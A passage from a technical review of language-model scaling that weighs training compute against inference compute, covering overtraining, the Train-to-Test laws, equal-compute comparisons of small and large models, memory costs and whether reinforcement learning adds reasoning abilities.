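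Villalobos and Atkinson had little confidence in the first of these figures. They extrapolated the curve over twice the range of the data, and pass@k for Minerva, a mathematics model, eventually levelled off as samples increased. They also observed the third rate only in programming and formal proof.

Even if the rates are right, trading training for inference saves compute only up to a certain number of answers. Chinchilla, for example, took 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train and uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 1,000 tokens. Training with a tenth of the compute saves 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If each answer then takes 30 times as much inference compute, the extra inference uses up the saving after about 130 million answers. With a thousandth of the training compute and a million times the inference compute, the saving is gone after about 4,300 answers. This might suit someone who wants a few very valuable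 programs or proofs, but a public chatbot would give that many answers almost immediately.

Villalobos and Atkinson could not fit a rate for chain of thought because models at the time either used it or didn't, and there was little data on varying amounts. Reasoning models have since made the length of the chain adjustable, so the analysis lacks a rate for the technique that now matters most. Their forecast about deployment has held up better. They expected that companies could get noticeably better results from existing models by using more inference compute, but would offer this to few customers because of the expense.

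They also described the reverse trade, in which a developer could increase training compute 10 to 100 times to cut the inference compute per answer by at least a factor of 10 at the same performance. This is the more attractive option when the model has enough users.

### Training smaller models for longer

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, calculated when this reverse trade pays. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana and colleagues instead fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute over the model's life:

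minimise 6ND + 2N·D_inf, with L(N, D) held constant

D_inf is the number of tokens the model will process for users. The larger it is, the more a developer should overtrain, and solving for the minimum shows by how much.

Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects 10 trillion tokens of use. According to Sardana and colleagues, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data. This raises training compute by 29% but cuts inference compute by 55%, so total compute falls by 28%. The smaller model is trained on about six times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla formula recommends. The correction is small when little use is expected. For the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion tokens of use, the best choice is a 6-billion-parameter model trained on 18% more data.

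Under this formula, heavier use of a model is a reason to spend more compute on training it rather than a substitute for training. But inference here means total use, with one answer per question. Longer chains of thought count only as extra tokens in D_inf, which favours a still smaller model, and the formula leaves out any improvement in the answers. The developer also has to predict demand before training starts.

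Counting FLOP understates the effect, because chips generate text inefficiently. Sardana and colleagues assumed that training uses 50% of a chip's theoretical speed and generation uses 1%. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters needs 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

To find out whether small models keep improving with more data, they trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model, and at up to 1,000 for the larger ones they tested that far. But it fell more slowly than the Chinchilla formula predicted when they fitted it only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter. None of their fits matched the longest runs of the smallest model well. Any law that extrapolates from ordinary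 training runs to heavily overtrained ones probably also overestimates the benefit of more tokens.

Sardana and colleagues also assumed an unlimited supply of good text. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation*, a critical review from 2026, points out that unique information, processed tokens and repeated passes over the same text are different resources. A developer who runs out of new text can't assume that training on another trillion tokens will help as much as the previous trillion did.

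### The Train-to-Test laws

The Train-to-Test laws, or T², which Roberts and colleagues published in April 2026, add repeated attempts at the same question. Earlier experiments, such as those of Snell and colleagues, took existing models and compared ways of using them. Roberts and colleagues asked which model a developer should train in the first place, if it is going to answer each question k times. They looked for the values of N, D and k that give the best result within two budgets:

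- 6ND ≤ C_train, for training;
- 2Nk ≤ C_inf, for inference.

The second budget counts one token per attempt, so attempts of 1,000 tokens would make it 1,000 times larger. This count assumes that all models' attempts are equally long. It also leaves out the extra compute for processing earlier text, which would matter for long chains of thought.

One of their inference budgets is 140 billion FLOP, about the compute for one token from the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. The same amount pays for 10 attempts from a model with 7 billion parameters, or 70 attempts from one with 1 billion. If all three models must also have the same training compute as Chinchilla, the smaller ones see far more text:

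| Parameters | Attempts | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Single-attempt success needed to match 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1 | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 50% |
| 7 billion | 10 | 14 trillion | 2,000 | 6.7% |
| 1 billion | 70 | 98 trillion | 98,000 | 1.0% |

The last column applies the pass@k formula to a single question. If the large model gets a question right half the time, the 7-billion-parameter model needs to succeed in one of every 15 attempts on average to do equally well. It does better than the large model if its longer training raises its success rate above that.

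Roberts and colleagues treat the training and inference budgets as separate, and use the laws to choose what shape of model to train once both are set. Used this way, the laws don't determine how to divide compute between training and inference. Their question is therefore narrower than whether inference can replace a larger training run.

Roberts and colleagues fitted two versions. The first adds a term for attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

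L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

L is now the average of −log(pass@k) over the questions in a task, so lower is still better. With the training and inference budgets fixed, D = C_train/6N and k = C_inf/2N. A larger N then reduces the parameter term but increases the other two, because the model sees fewer tokens and gets fewer attempts. The Chinchilla formula includes only the penalty for fewer tokens. Adding the penalty for fewer attempts lowers the best N whatever the data, provided that extra attempts help at all, so the fit determines only how much smaller the model should be.

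This version also can't be used to test whether training and inference are complements, because it sets the interaction between training and sampling to zero. Going from k₁ to k₂ attempts lowers L by G/k₁^γ − G/k₂^γ, which contains neither N nor D, so a badly trained model and a well-trained one gain the same amount. The formula that Villalobos and Atkinson fitted to Hex has the same property on the Elo scale. In percentage points, however, the additive version makes training and inference complements by construction, since the same reduction in L multiplies every success rate by the same factor, which adds more points to a high rate than to a low one.

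When Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted scaling laws to the Pythia models, the exponent on pretraining compute rose with the number of attempts. The additive formula can't reproduce that, which is a reason to doubt the zero.

The second version predicts accuracy and does allow an interaction. It works in three steps:

1. The ordinary Chinchilla formula predicts a loss from N and D.
2. Fitted curves convert this loss into two numbers, the average success rate of a single attempt, μ, and a concentration, ν, which is high when the questions are about equally hard for the model and low when they differ widely. Together they define a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, which describes how success rates vary across questions.
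3. Averaging pass@k over this distribution gives the predicted accuracy:

pass@k = 1 − B(a, b + k) / B(a, b), where a = μν and b = (1 − μ)ν

B is the Beta function, not the constant B in the Chinchilla formula. The concentration ν makes a large difference. With an average success rate of 10% and ten attempts, pass@10 is 65% if every question is equally hard. It is 53% with ν = 10 and only 26% with ν = 1, when the model nearly always solves a few questions and almost never solves the rest.

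Since μ and ν both depend on the predicted loss, the benefit of extra attempts can grow or shrink as training improves the model. But N and D affect the result only through that loss, so two models with the same predicted loss must gain equally from sampling, even if one is large and briefly trained and the other is small and heavily overtrained. Roberts and colleagues used this version to find the best model and did not report a direct test of complementarity.

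#### What they trained and found

The data came from 106 checkpoints, or saved models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters and roughly 50 million to 120 billion training tokens. Of these, 85 came from an existing collection and 21 were new, heavily overtrained models. (One passage of the paper gives 16 new ones, but only 21 makes the total right.)

Roberts and colleagues tested the models on eight tasks. Four were existing benchmarks: LAMBADA, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage, and the science question sets ARC-Easy, SciQ and OpenBookQA. They generated the other four with GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6. These cover simple facts, multi-step arithmetic, everyday cause and effect, and spatial reasoning, with 1,000 short questions per task. For every question, they measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer text, from which pass@k can be calculated.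 The models did not write chains of thought.

Both versions put the best model far into the overtraining range, and the accuracy version puts it further. When Roberts and colleagues fitted the laws to only the 85 older checkpoints and predicted the results of the new ones, the average relative error was 2.8% for the additive version and 8.4% for the accuracy version. The additive version predicts loss rather than accuracy, so its smaller error doesn't show that it is closer to the truth. Both versions predicted better results than the overtrained models achieved, the same bias that Sardana and colleagues had found.

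The direct comparison is more convincing than the curves. In it, every model has a training budget of 2.56 × 10^19 FLOP and an inference budget of 2 × 10^9. The numbers of attempts below are rounded and follow from the inference budget.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Pass@k | "Chinchilla-optimal" model | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37 million parameters, 27 attempts | 49.9% | 455 million, 2 attempts | 27.3% |
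| Arithmetic in steps | 37 million, 27 attempts | 57.9% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 18.4% |
| Simple facts | 84 million, 12 attempts | 14.6% | 901 million, 1 attempt | 5.8% |
| ARC-Easy | 149 million, 7 attempts | 0.14% | 611 million, 2 attempts | 0.07% |

The overtrained model also did better on the other four tasks. At this training budget, the model with 37 million parameters was trained on about 3,100 tokens per parameter and the one with 901 million on about 5, so "Chinchilla-optimal" in this comparison doesn't mean the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The margins on ARC-Easy are hundredths of a percentage point, too small to support much of a conclusion. The best model size was larger for simple facts, which would fit Epoch's exception for factual knowledge, though one synthetic task is weak evidence.

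Roberts and colleagues then fine-tuned the checkpoints on the three tasks that have training sets. Overtraining remained the better choice on all three, although the optimal amount under the fitted laws was somewhat smaller. After fine-tuning on the answers, the best overtrained model scored 66.8% on SciQ and the model it was compared with scored 57.6%, up from 1.2% and 0.22%. On ARC-Easy, the scores after fine-tuning were 8.2% and 3.4%. The smaller optimal amount is consistent with other researchers' finding that overtrained models are harder to fine-tune. None of the post-training used reinforcement learning, so it remains unknown whether a small overtrained model would gain as much from reasoning training as a larger one.

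The forecasts for large models are much less reliable because they extend to training budgets of 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the largest run in the data. At that budget, a model with 7 billion parameters would train on about 240 trillion tokens.

#### If nobody can tell which attempt is right

All of these results use pass@k, which assumes a perfect check for correct answers. In programming, a good set of tests comes close to one. LAMBADA has no comparable check, so a system that proposes 27 possible last words for a passage, one of them right, has not predicted the last word.

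If the system picks one of its attempts at random, its accuracy is the same as with a single attempt, however large k is. The last term of the additive formula then drops out, and the best model is the one the ordinary Chinchilla formula would give. Real selection methods fall between random choice and a perfect check, and AlphaCode's limit of ten submissions gives some idea of how much of the trade between training and inference can disappear.

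*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation* also reads the T² result narrowly. It accepts the argument for pass@k under the T² paper's approximation of compute, but finds no single exponent or balance between model size and inference that holds across tasks. That seems right. The laws give a developer of a code model with good tests a reason to train a smaller model and sample more, but they give no such reason for open-ended writing.

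### How far frontier models may be overtrained

Developers of the largest models rarely publish parameter and token counts. Reiner Pope, head of the chip company MatX and a former Google engineer, estimated the degree of overtraining indirectly in a 2026 lecture for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, an investor in MatX. Pope started from the rule of thumb that when one cost falls as another rises, their sum is often lowest where the two are about equal. He applied this to the costs of pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference for users.

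All three costs are proportional to the number of active parameters, so that number cancels out when the costs are set equal. If only FLOP mattered, equal costs would mean three inference tokens for each pretraining token. But inference uses chips less efficiently, and Pope concluded after adjusting for this that the number of tokens should be roughly the same for each.

He then guessed that a frontier model has about 100 billion active parameters and serves 50 million tokens per second for two months, or about 200 trillion tokens. The Chinchilla rule would give such a model 2 trillion training tokens, so training it on 200 trillion would overtrain it by a factor of 100. Patel had heard a figure of 150 trillion training tokens, which would be consistent with this estimate, but called it poorly sourced.

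The weak point in the factor of 100 is that it depends on a separate guess about the model's size. The parameter count cancels out of the equal-cost rule, so the rule can't determine how large the model should be. With 400 billion active parameters, the same token counts would give a factor of 25.

The approach of Sardana and colleagues offers a check. Assume that both exponents in the Chinchilla formula equal α, and let r be the number of tokens per parameter as a multiple of the Chinchilla ratio. The cheapest way to reach a given loss then satisfies

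r^α = 1 + (later costs / pretraining cost)

where later costs cover both reinforcement learning and inference for users. With α = 0.35, equal costs give r of about 7. Pope's three-way split, in which later costs are twice the pretraining cost, gives about 23. A factor of 100 would be the best choice only if later costs were about four times the pretraining cost. So Pope's reasoning supports heavy overtraining, but his figure is probably too high for a model that follows his own split, unless developers have other reasons to keep models small, such as speed.

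Small models, at least, have been trained at about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio of tokens to parameters. Sardana and colleagues cite Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on 15 trillion tokens, or 1,875 per parameter. If Pope's guesses also hold for a frontier model, demand for inference would have made its pretraining run about 100 times larger. The run would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with 1.2 × 10^24 for a model of the same size at the Chinchilla ratio.

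## Experiments that give small and large models the same compute

Predicting results outside the data used to fit a scaling law requires extrapolation. Researchers can avoid this by giving a small and a large model the same compute budget and counting each model's correct answers. If the budget includes pretraining, the comparison helps determine whether the larger model is worth training at all, but if it covers only the compute spent on each question, the comparison shows which of two finished models to run.

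### A small model against one 14 times larger

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used 500 problems from MATH to compare a small version of PaLM 2, a Google language model, with one that had about 14 times as many parameters and the same amount of pretraining data. The large model gave one answer per problem, and the small model could use extra inference compute until the two models' total compute, including pretraining, was equal.

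The estimates of 6ND for training and 2N per generated token determine how much extra that is. A model with M times the parameters costs M times as much both to train and to run. For the same total, the small model can multiply its inference compute by

M + 3(M − 1)/R

where R is the number of tokens the model will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it saw in pretraining. The first term reflects cheaper tokens. The second is the saving on pretraining, spread over all the questions the model will ever answer. For M = 14, the three values of R that Snell and colleagues tested give:

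| R | Inference compute the small model can use, relative to one answer |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258 times |
| 0.79 | 63 times |
| 22 | 16 times |

The fewer questions a model will answer, the more compute it can use on each. A heavily used model gets little more than the factor of 14. Reiner Pope guesses that frontier models generate about as many tokens as they train on, which would put R near 1.

In one set of tests, the small model used its compute to revise its own answers, after fine-tuning on sequences of wrong answers followed by a right one. It also turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones, so a vote or a verifier had to pick an answer from the whole sequence of attempts. In the other tests, it used its compute for a search guided by a verifier that scored each step of a solution. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty bins, based on how often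 the small model solved them in 2,048 attempts, and used the best settings for each bin. This gave about the same accuracy as plain best-of-N sampling with up to four times less compute.

On easy and medium problems, the small model generally beat the large one, especially at low R. On hard problems, or when R was 22, the large model usually did better. In the hardest bin, no method made much progress at any budget.

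Part of this result follows from the design, because problems count as "hard" when the small model rarely solves them. Several choices also favored the small model. The large model got no extra inference compute, so the experiment tests substitution but not complementarity. It also had no more training data than the small one, which is not the best use of 14 times the pretraining compute. The compute budget excluded the verifier's training and the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty, which is about eight times the largest allowance in the table. These choices make the small model's wins on easy problems less certain than its losses on hard ones.

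### Repeated sampling and voting

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues matched only inference compute. They sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and measured coverage (pass@k). At equal compute, the small model gets roughly nine attempts for each one by the large model.

The 8-billion-parameter model had higher coverage at every budget on GSM8K, MATH, and MiniF2F, a set of mathematical statements to prove in a formal language. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the 70-billion-parameter model was almost always better. The small model probably did worse there because its chance of writing a correct program was too low for nine times the attempts to make up the difference. Checking answers wasn't the obstacle, since CodeContests has automatic tests. None of the models in the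 older Pythia family solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, and Brown and colleagues suspect that the models were trained on too little code.

The wins on MATH and GSM8K are measured by coverage, which assumes a perfect automatic check of the answers, but users have no such check on these benchmarks. When the 8-billion-parameter model went from 100 to 10,000 samples on MATH, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. Accuracy with the best of three practical selection methods, based on voting and a reward model, rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Brown and colleagues checked 105 chains of thought on GSM8K by hand and found over 90% sound, so the right answers were mostly not lucky guesses, but the selection methods often failed to pick them out from the wrong ones. On MiniF2F, a proof checker can identify correct proofs, so users can get the small model's advantage in practice.

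Software falls somewhere in between. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real programming issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 29.6% with five attempts per issue, at a total cost of $10.80. GPT-4o solved 24.0% with one attempt per issue and cost $39. With 250 attempts, the DeepSeek model solved 56%. But the tests used to check solutions were sometimes unreliable. For 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite issues, they gave inconsistent results on the same program, and on 35 of 122 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, they rejected solutions listed as correct.

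Brown and colleagues also noticed that coverage curves for models of one family have nearly the same shape when plotted against the logarithm of the number of samples, and are only shifted sideways. A smaller model therefore needs a roughly fixed multiple of a larger model's samples to reach the same coverage, whatever the target. This is close to the multiplicative trade that *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* assumes. The pattern breaks down on CodeContests, where the Pythia models had zero coverage.

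Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, looked for the best model size at each inference budget when the system has to choose an answer. They fine-tuned Pythia models of several sizes and used weighted majority voting, in which a reward model's score decides how much each vote counts. On GSM8K, small models were best at low budgets, but their accuracy levelled off first, and larger models then overtook them. The fitted relation between inference budget C and best size N was

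log₁₀ C = 1.19 log₁₀ N + 2.03

Solving for N shows that ten times the inference compute calls for a model about 6.9 times as large, which leaves enough compute to generate only 1.4 times as many tokens. The paper's fit therefore puts most of any additional inference compute into model size, although people often cite the paper in favor of small models. Wu and colleagues also proved that, as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of voting converges to a limit set by the model and, if there is one, the reward model.

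In the paper's better-known result, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llemma, a family of mathematics models, reached about the same accuracy as the 34-billion version with half the compute. The same 34-billion-parameter reward model scored both versions' solutions, but the paper's compute figures seem to leave it out, because the larger version's compute per solution is 4.8 times the smaller's, almost exactly the ratio of their sizes. If the reward model reads each solution once, the smaller version's total compute is about one and a half times the larger's. The saving would then remain only for plain majority voting, which doesn't use a reward model.

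### What changed after 2024

PaLM 2, Llama 3 and Llemma were not reasoning models, so the researchers had to add verifiers, voting or special training in revision to help them use more inference compute well. Snell and colleagues expected later models to learn revision and checking as part of their normal training, and reinforcement learning has largely taught them to. Training also changes which questions benefit from extra inference, and R1-Zero's results on the hardest level of MATH show that these can come to include hard problems.

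Verifier-guided search also achieved stronger results than in 2024. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter model beat a 405-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, and that a 7-billion-parameter model beat o1 and DeepSeek-R1. It also found that the best method depends heavily on the model, the verifier and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared inference methods on eight models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no method was always best.

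*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compares the accuracy and compute per question of 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks. Models with 1 to 8 billion parameters often matched models with more than 30 billion by reasoning for longer, and still used less compute. Accuracy levelled off beyond a certain compute budget, which was higher for harder benchmarks. Prucs and colleagues conclude that inference compute can efficiently replace parameters.

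This evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The 19 models differ in age, data and post-training as well as size, and Prucs and colleagues report that newer models are more accurate with the same compute. A recent small model that matches an older large one may do so because of better training. They also found that 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones, so a long chain of thought is often a sign that the model is having difficulty.

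### When reading from memory counts as a cost

All these comparisons count arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, added the cost of moving data, which matters because chips can calculate much faster than they can read from memory. To write each new token, a model reads stored data about every earlier token in the text, called the key-value cache. A company that serves many users at once can load the model's parameters once for the whole batch, but every chain of thought has its own cache. For a short prompt and a single chain of L tokens, the cost is roughly

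2NL + (r + I)·D·L²

where D is the size of the cache per token, r accounts for the arithmetic on the cache, and I is the number of operations the chip could perform in the time it takes to read one unit of data. The first term is the familiar estimate. The second grows with the square of the length. Arithmetic alone would keep it small until the chain is very long, but with memory included, Sadhukhan and colleagues estimate that beyond 4,096 tokens it is already 10 to 1,000 times the first.

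This hurts small models most, because their caches aren't much smaller than those of large models. In the Qwen3 family, doubling the parameters makes the cache only 1.18 times as large. At 32,000 tokens, the model with 0.6 billion parameters needs 3.5 gigabytes for its cache, about three times the size of the model itself, while the one with 32 billion needs 8 gigabytes. If we count only arithmetic operations, generating 8,000 tokens with the 14-billion model is equivalent to generating about 24,000 with the 4-billion model. When the cache dominates, the equivalent is only 9,000, and the small model can't make up for much with the extra thousand tokens.

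Sadhukhan and colleagues then looked for the best combination of model size and reasoning length at each budget on AIME problems. Up to about 14 billion parameters, switching to a larger model was better than letting a small one reason for longer. Only the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter models made good use of more than 10,000 tokens. Repeated sampling with a perfect check gave a similar threshold. Choosing the combination by this fuller measure of resources, which the T² laws don't use, could cut the amount needed for a given accuracy by up to two-thirds.

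The threshold depends on the hardware and on how the model handles its cache. For models distilled from R1, it was about 7 billion parameters. With sparse attention, in which each new token uses only the most relevant part of the cache, the second term grows in proportion to length, and the small Qwen3 models became competitive again. Some of the largest gains assume an ideal choice of what to read and how to divide the budget for every problem. On a personal computer that serves one user, reading the parameters can be the main bottleneck, which again favors small models. *Kinetics* also leaves out training compute, so its advice to use a larger model assumes that one has already been trained.

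### Harder problems, but equally long answers

*Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, September 2026) measures the effect of model size within one family of reasoning models. It tests five R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on four tasks whose difficulty can be set exactly: adding n numbers, checking whether n brackets nest properly, deciding whether a string of n digits contains an even number of ones, and finding an item in a list of n. The study uses 100 problems for each task and size, with n from 2 to 500.

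Accuracy fell roughly exponentially as problems grew. If it starts near 100% and falls towards zero, the chance of solving a problem of size n is about e^(−n/ν), so a larger ν means a slower decline. The scale ν rose from 26 for the smallest model to 364 for the largest, in proportion to N^0.69, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent: 0.53 to 0.85). Doubling the parameters therefore let a model handle problems about 1.6 times as large. The best estimates of the exponent were also between 0 and 1 on the other tasks, so larger models solved harder problems, but with diminishing gains.

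The length of correct answers grew with n but showed no consistent relation to model size, apart from weak effects on some tasks. An answer from the 70-billion-parameter model therefore takes about 47 times as much arithmetic as one from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is the ratio of their sizes.

These figures allow a rough equal-compute comparison that Laber and colleagues did not make. Give the smallest model 47 attempts, assume a perfect check, and apply the simple exponential:

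| Numbers to add | 1.5 billion, 1 attempt | 1.5 billion, 47 attempts | 70 billion, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 100 | 2.3% | 66% | 76% |
| 200 | 0.05% | 2.4% | 58% |

With 50 numbers the small model easily outperforms the large one, but with 200 it would need about 1,700 attempts to match it. The table still overstates the small model's performance, because it assumes that all sums of the same length are equally hard and that failed attempts are no longer than successful ones. Checking a sum is also not much easier than doing the addition.

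In the other experiments too, extra inference replaces size only when the small model sometimes succeeds and something can identify the right answer. Coverage on MATH meets only the first condition, and CodeContests meets only the second. When a small model's success rate falls exponentially with difficulty, the number of attempts it needs grows exponentially and soon exceeds any fixed budget.

### Whether distillation hides the training compute

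The R1-Distill models complicate this, because much of the training compute behind them went into another model, R1. As *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains, DeepSeek fine-tuned small base models on R1's outputs instead of applying reinforcement learning to them. If the 800,000 examples averaged 5,000 tokens, training a 7-billion-parameter model on them once would take about 1.7 × 10^20 FLOP. Pretraining R1's base model took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly 20,000 times as much.

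Someone who downloads the finished model can ignore the compute that went into R1, and for them a small model with a long chain of thought can replace a bigger one on many questions. A developer who wants to avoid the large training run can't get the same result this way, because the small model learned from R1, which required such a run. Comparisons between model families, like that of Prucs and colleagues, can therefore overstate the gains from inference by including gains that came from a teacher's training.

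The R1-Distill models all had the same teacher, so the teacher can't explain why the larger ones solve harder problems. Small models are still weak on hard questions after distillation. The lower threshold in *Kinetics*, 7 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, is consistent with the idea that distillation lets smaller models benefit from long reasoning, but the two families also differ in other ways.

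The finding about answer length is less secure. All five models learned to imitate R1's reasoning, and they may have copied its length too. Laber and colleagues acknowledge that distillation into different base models could confound their results, and the largest model is built on Llama while the others use Qwen. They also measured length only on correct answers. A small model's correct answers come disproportionately from problems that are easy for it, which could hide an advantage of the larger models.

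None of these experiments gives base models of different sizes the same reinforcement learning, without a teacher, and then compares them at equal total compute, which would be a cleaner test.

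## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or draws out those of the base model

Reasoning models gain from reinforcement learning as well as from longer answers, so whether these gains can replace a larger pretraining run depends on what reinforcement learning does to the base model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may only make a model reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In that case, pretraining would set the limit on reasoning, and raising that limit would require a better base model. If RLVR can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before, developers could use some of the compute for larger pretraining runs on reinforcement learning instead.

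RLVR can reinforce only right answers that the model already produces, which is a reason to expect a limit on the abilities it can add. *DeepSeek-R1* explains its model's success in a similar way. Pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code had enabled the base model to write plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could pick out and improve the good ones. Still, practice on problems the model can solve might help it solve ones it couldn't before, so this argument alone doesn't settle the question.

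### The base model with hundreds of attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare base models with their RLVR-trained versions. If RLVR adds abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model misses even with hundreds of attempts. They tested mathematics on six benchmarks, ranging from GSM8K to AIME, using Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. They also tested programming and questions about images, using starting models that already had some post-training.

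With one attempt per problem, the models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models. As the number of attempts grew, the base models overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The pattern also held for models with specialized training that were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on AIME with one attempt.

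A small example shows how such a crossover can happen. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.1 and another with probability 0.02, and RLVR raises the first probability to 0.9 but lowers the second to zero. Average single-attempt accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but the trained model can never solve the second problem, so it can't exceed 50% however many attempts it gets. With 14 attempts at each problem, the base model solves more than half on average, and with 100 it solves 93%.

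Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, using the same algorithm as DeepSeek, and tested it at several points:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
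| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The loss on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, is about 43 of the 821 test problems. But most of it came after step 150, and at step 150 the trained model was slightly ahead of its base on MATH500. A model trained with another algorithm, Reinforce++, finished slightly ahead of the base model on both benchmarks at k = 256. Yue and colleagues' summary that base models consistently win at large k is therefore a little too strong for their own data, which show coverage about the same after short training and lower after longer training.

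Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. Of the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model failed on four that its starting model could solve and solved one that its starting model could not. On the only two problems they checked for this, the trained model's answers also had high probability under the base model.

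In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) similarly found that, across the benchmarks and sampling budgets they used, more questions lost a verified correct answer after RLVR than gained one.

Even if RLVR only makes existing abilities more reliable, it can still improve a model a great deal before reaching the base model's limits. On Omni-MATH, the base model solved 69% of the problems with 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues trained it with six algorithms, and after 150 or more training steps, none of the resulting models solved more than 28.3% with one attempt. If better reinforcement learning can make the base model's rare successes reliable, a developer could spend much more on it before needing a new base model.

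RLVR can also make repeated sampling less useful. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that extra attempts help most on problems where right answers are possible but rare. If training eliminates those answers, sampling and search have less to find. The paper recommends treating three goals separately: preserving rare right answers, strengthening reliable ones and discovering new ones. It says that ordinary RLVR does only the second.

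### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A high pass@k can also come from guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt as correct only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct, a measure they call CoT-Pass@K. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR, and had a smaller reasoning model check each chain of thought several times. By ordinary pass@k, which checks only the final answer, the base model caught up with enough attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result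 is the better evidence because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended.

The advantage was much smaller on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the base model solved most problems properly within a few attempts. There was no advantage on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They tested only one pair of models, and the automatic judge sometimes gave conflicting verdicts on the same response.

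Guessing can't explain everything that Yue and colleagues found. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a lucky guess has almost no chance of passing every test. They also checked the reasoning behind rare correct answers by hand. Of 25 GSM8K problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one sound solution. On AIME, 5 of 6 did, but six problems are too few to contradict Wen and colleagues, who also used a larger model.

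Wen and colleagues support their view with a proof about DeepSeek's training algorithm. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. In large groups of answers, the average advantage of a sound attempt is

(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is larger than β, so training makes sound reasoning more common even though the reward depends only on the answer. However, if p is zero, there are no sound attempts to reinforce. The proof therefore explains how RLVR can improve reasoning without showing that it can create reasoning the base model never produces.

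### Longer training and rarer solutions

Another objection, from NVIDIA's ProRL project on prolonged reinforcement learning, is that earlier runs may have been too short and covered too few subjects for real exploration. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new reasoning patterns after training but also some loss in pass@k.

*BroRL* (2025) reports that ProRL levelled off after 3,000 training steps, and tests continuing the training with 512 attempts at each problem instead of 16. With a similar total number of attempts, this raised the programming score by 1.48 points, compared with 0.74 for continuing with 16. On a broader set of reasoning puzzles, the score rose by over 1.5 points with 512 attempts and barely changed with 16.

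The size of the group determines which solutions training can find. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 contains a right answer 1.6% of the time, and a group of 512 contains one 40% of the time. Some problems that are out of reach at one training budget may therefore be within reach at a larger one. But BroRL's gains are small, and a higher score doesn't by itself show whether the model learned anything new.

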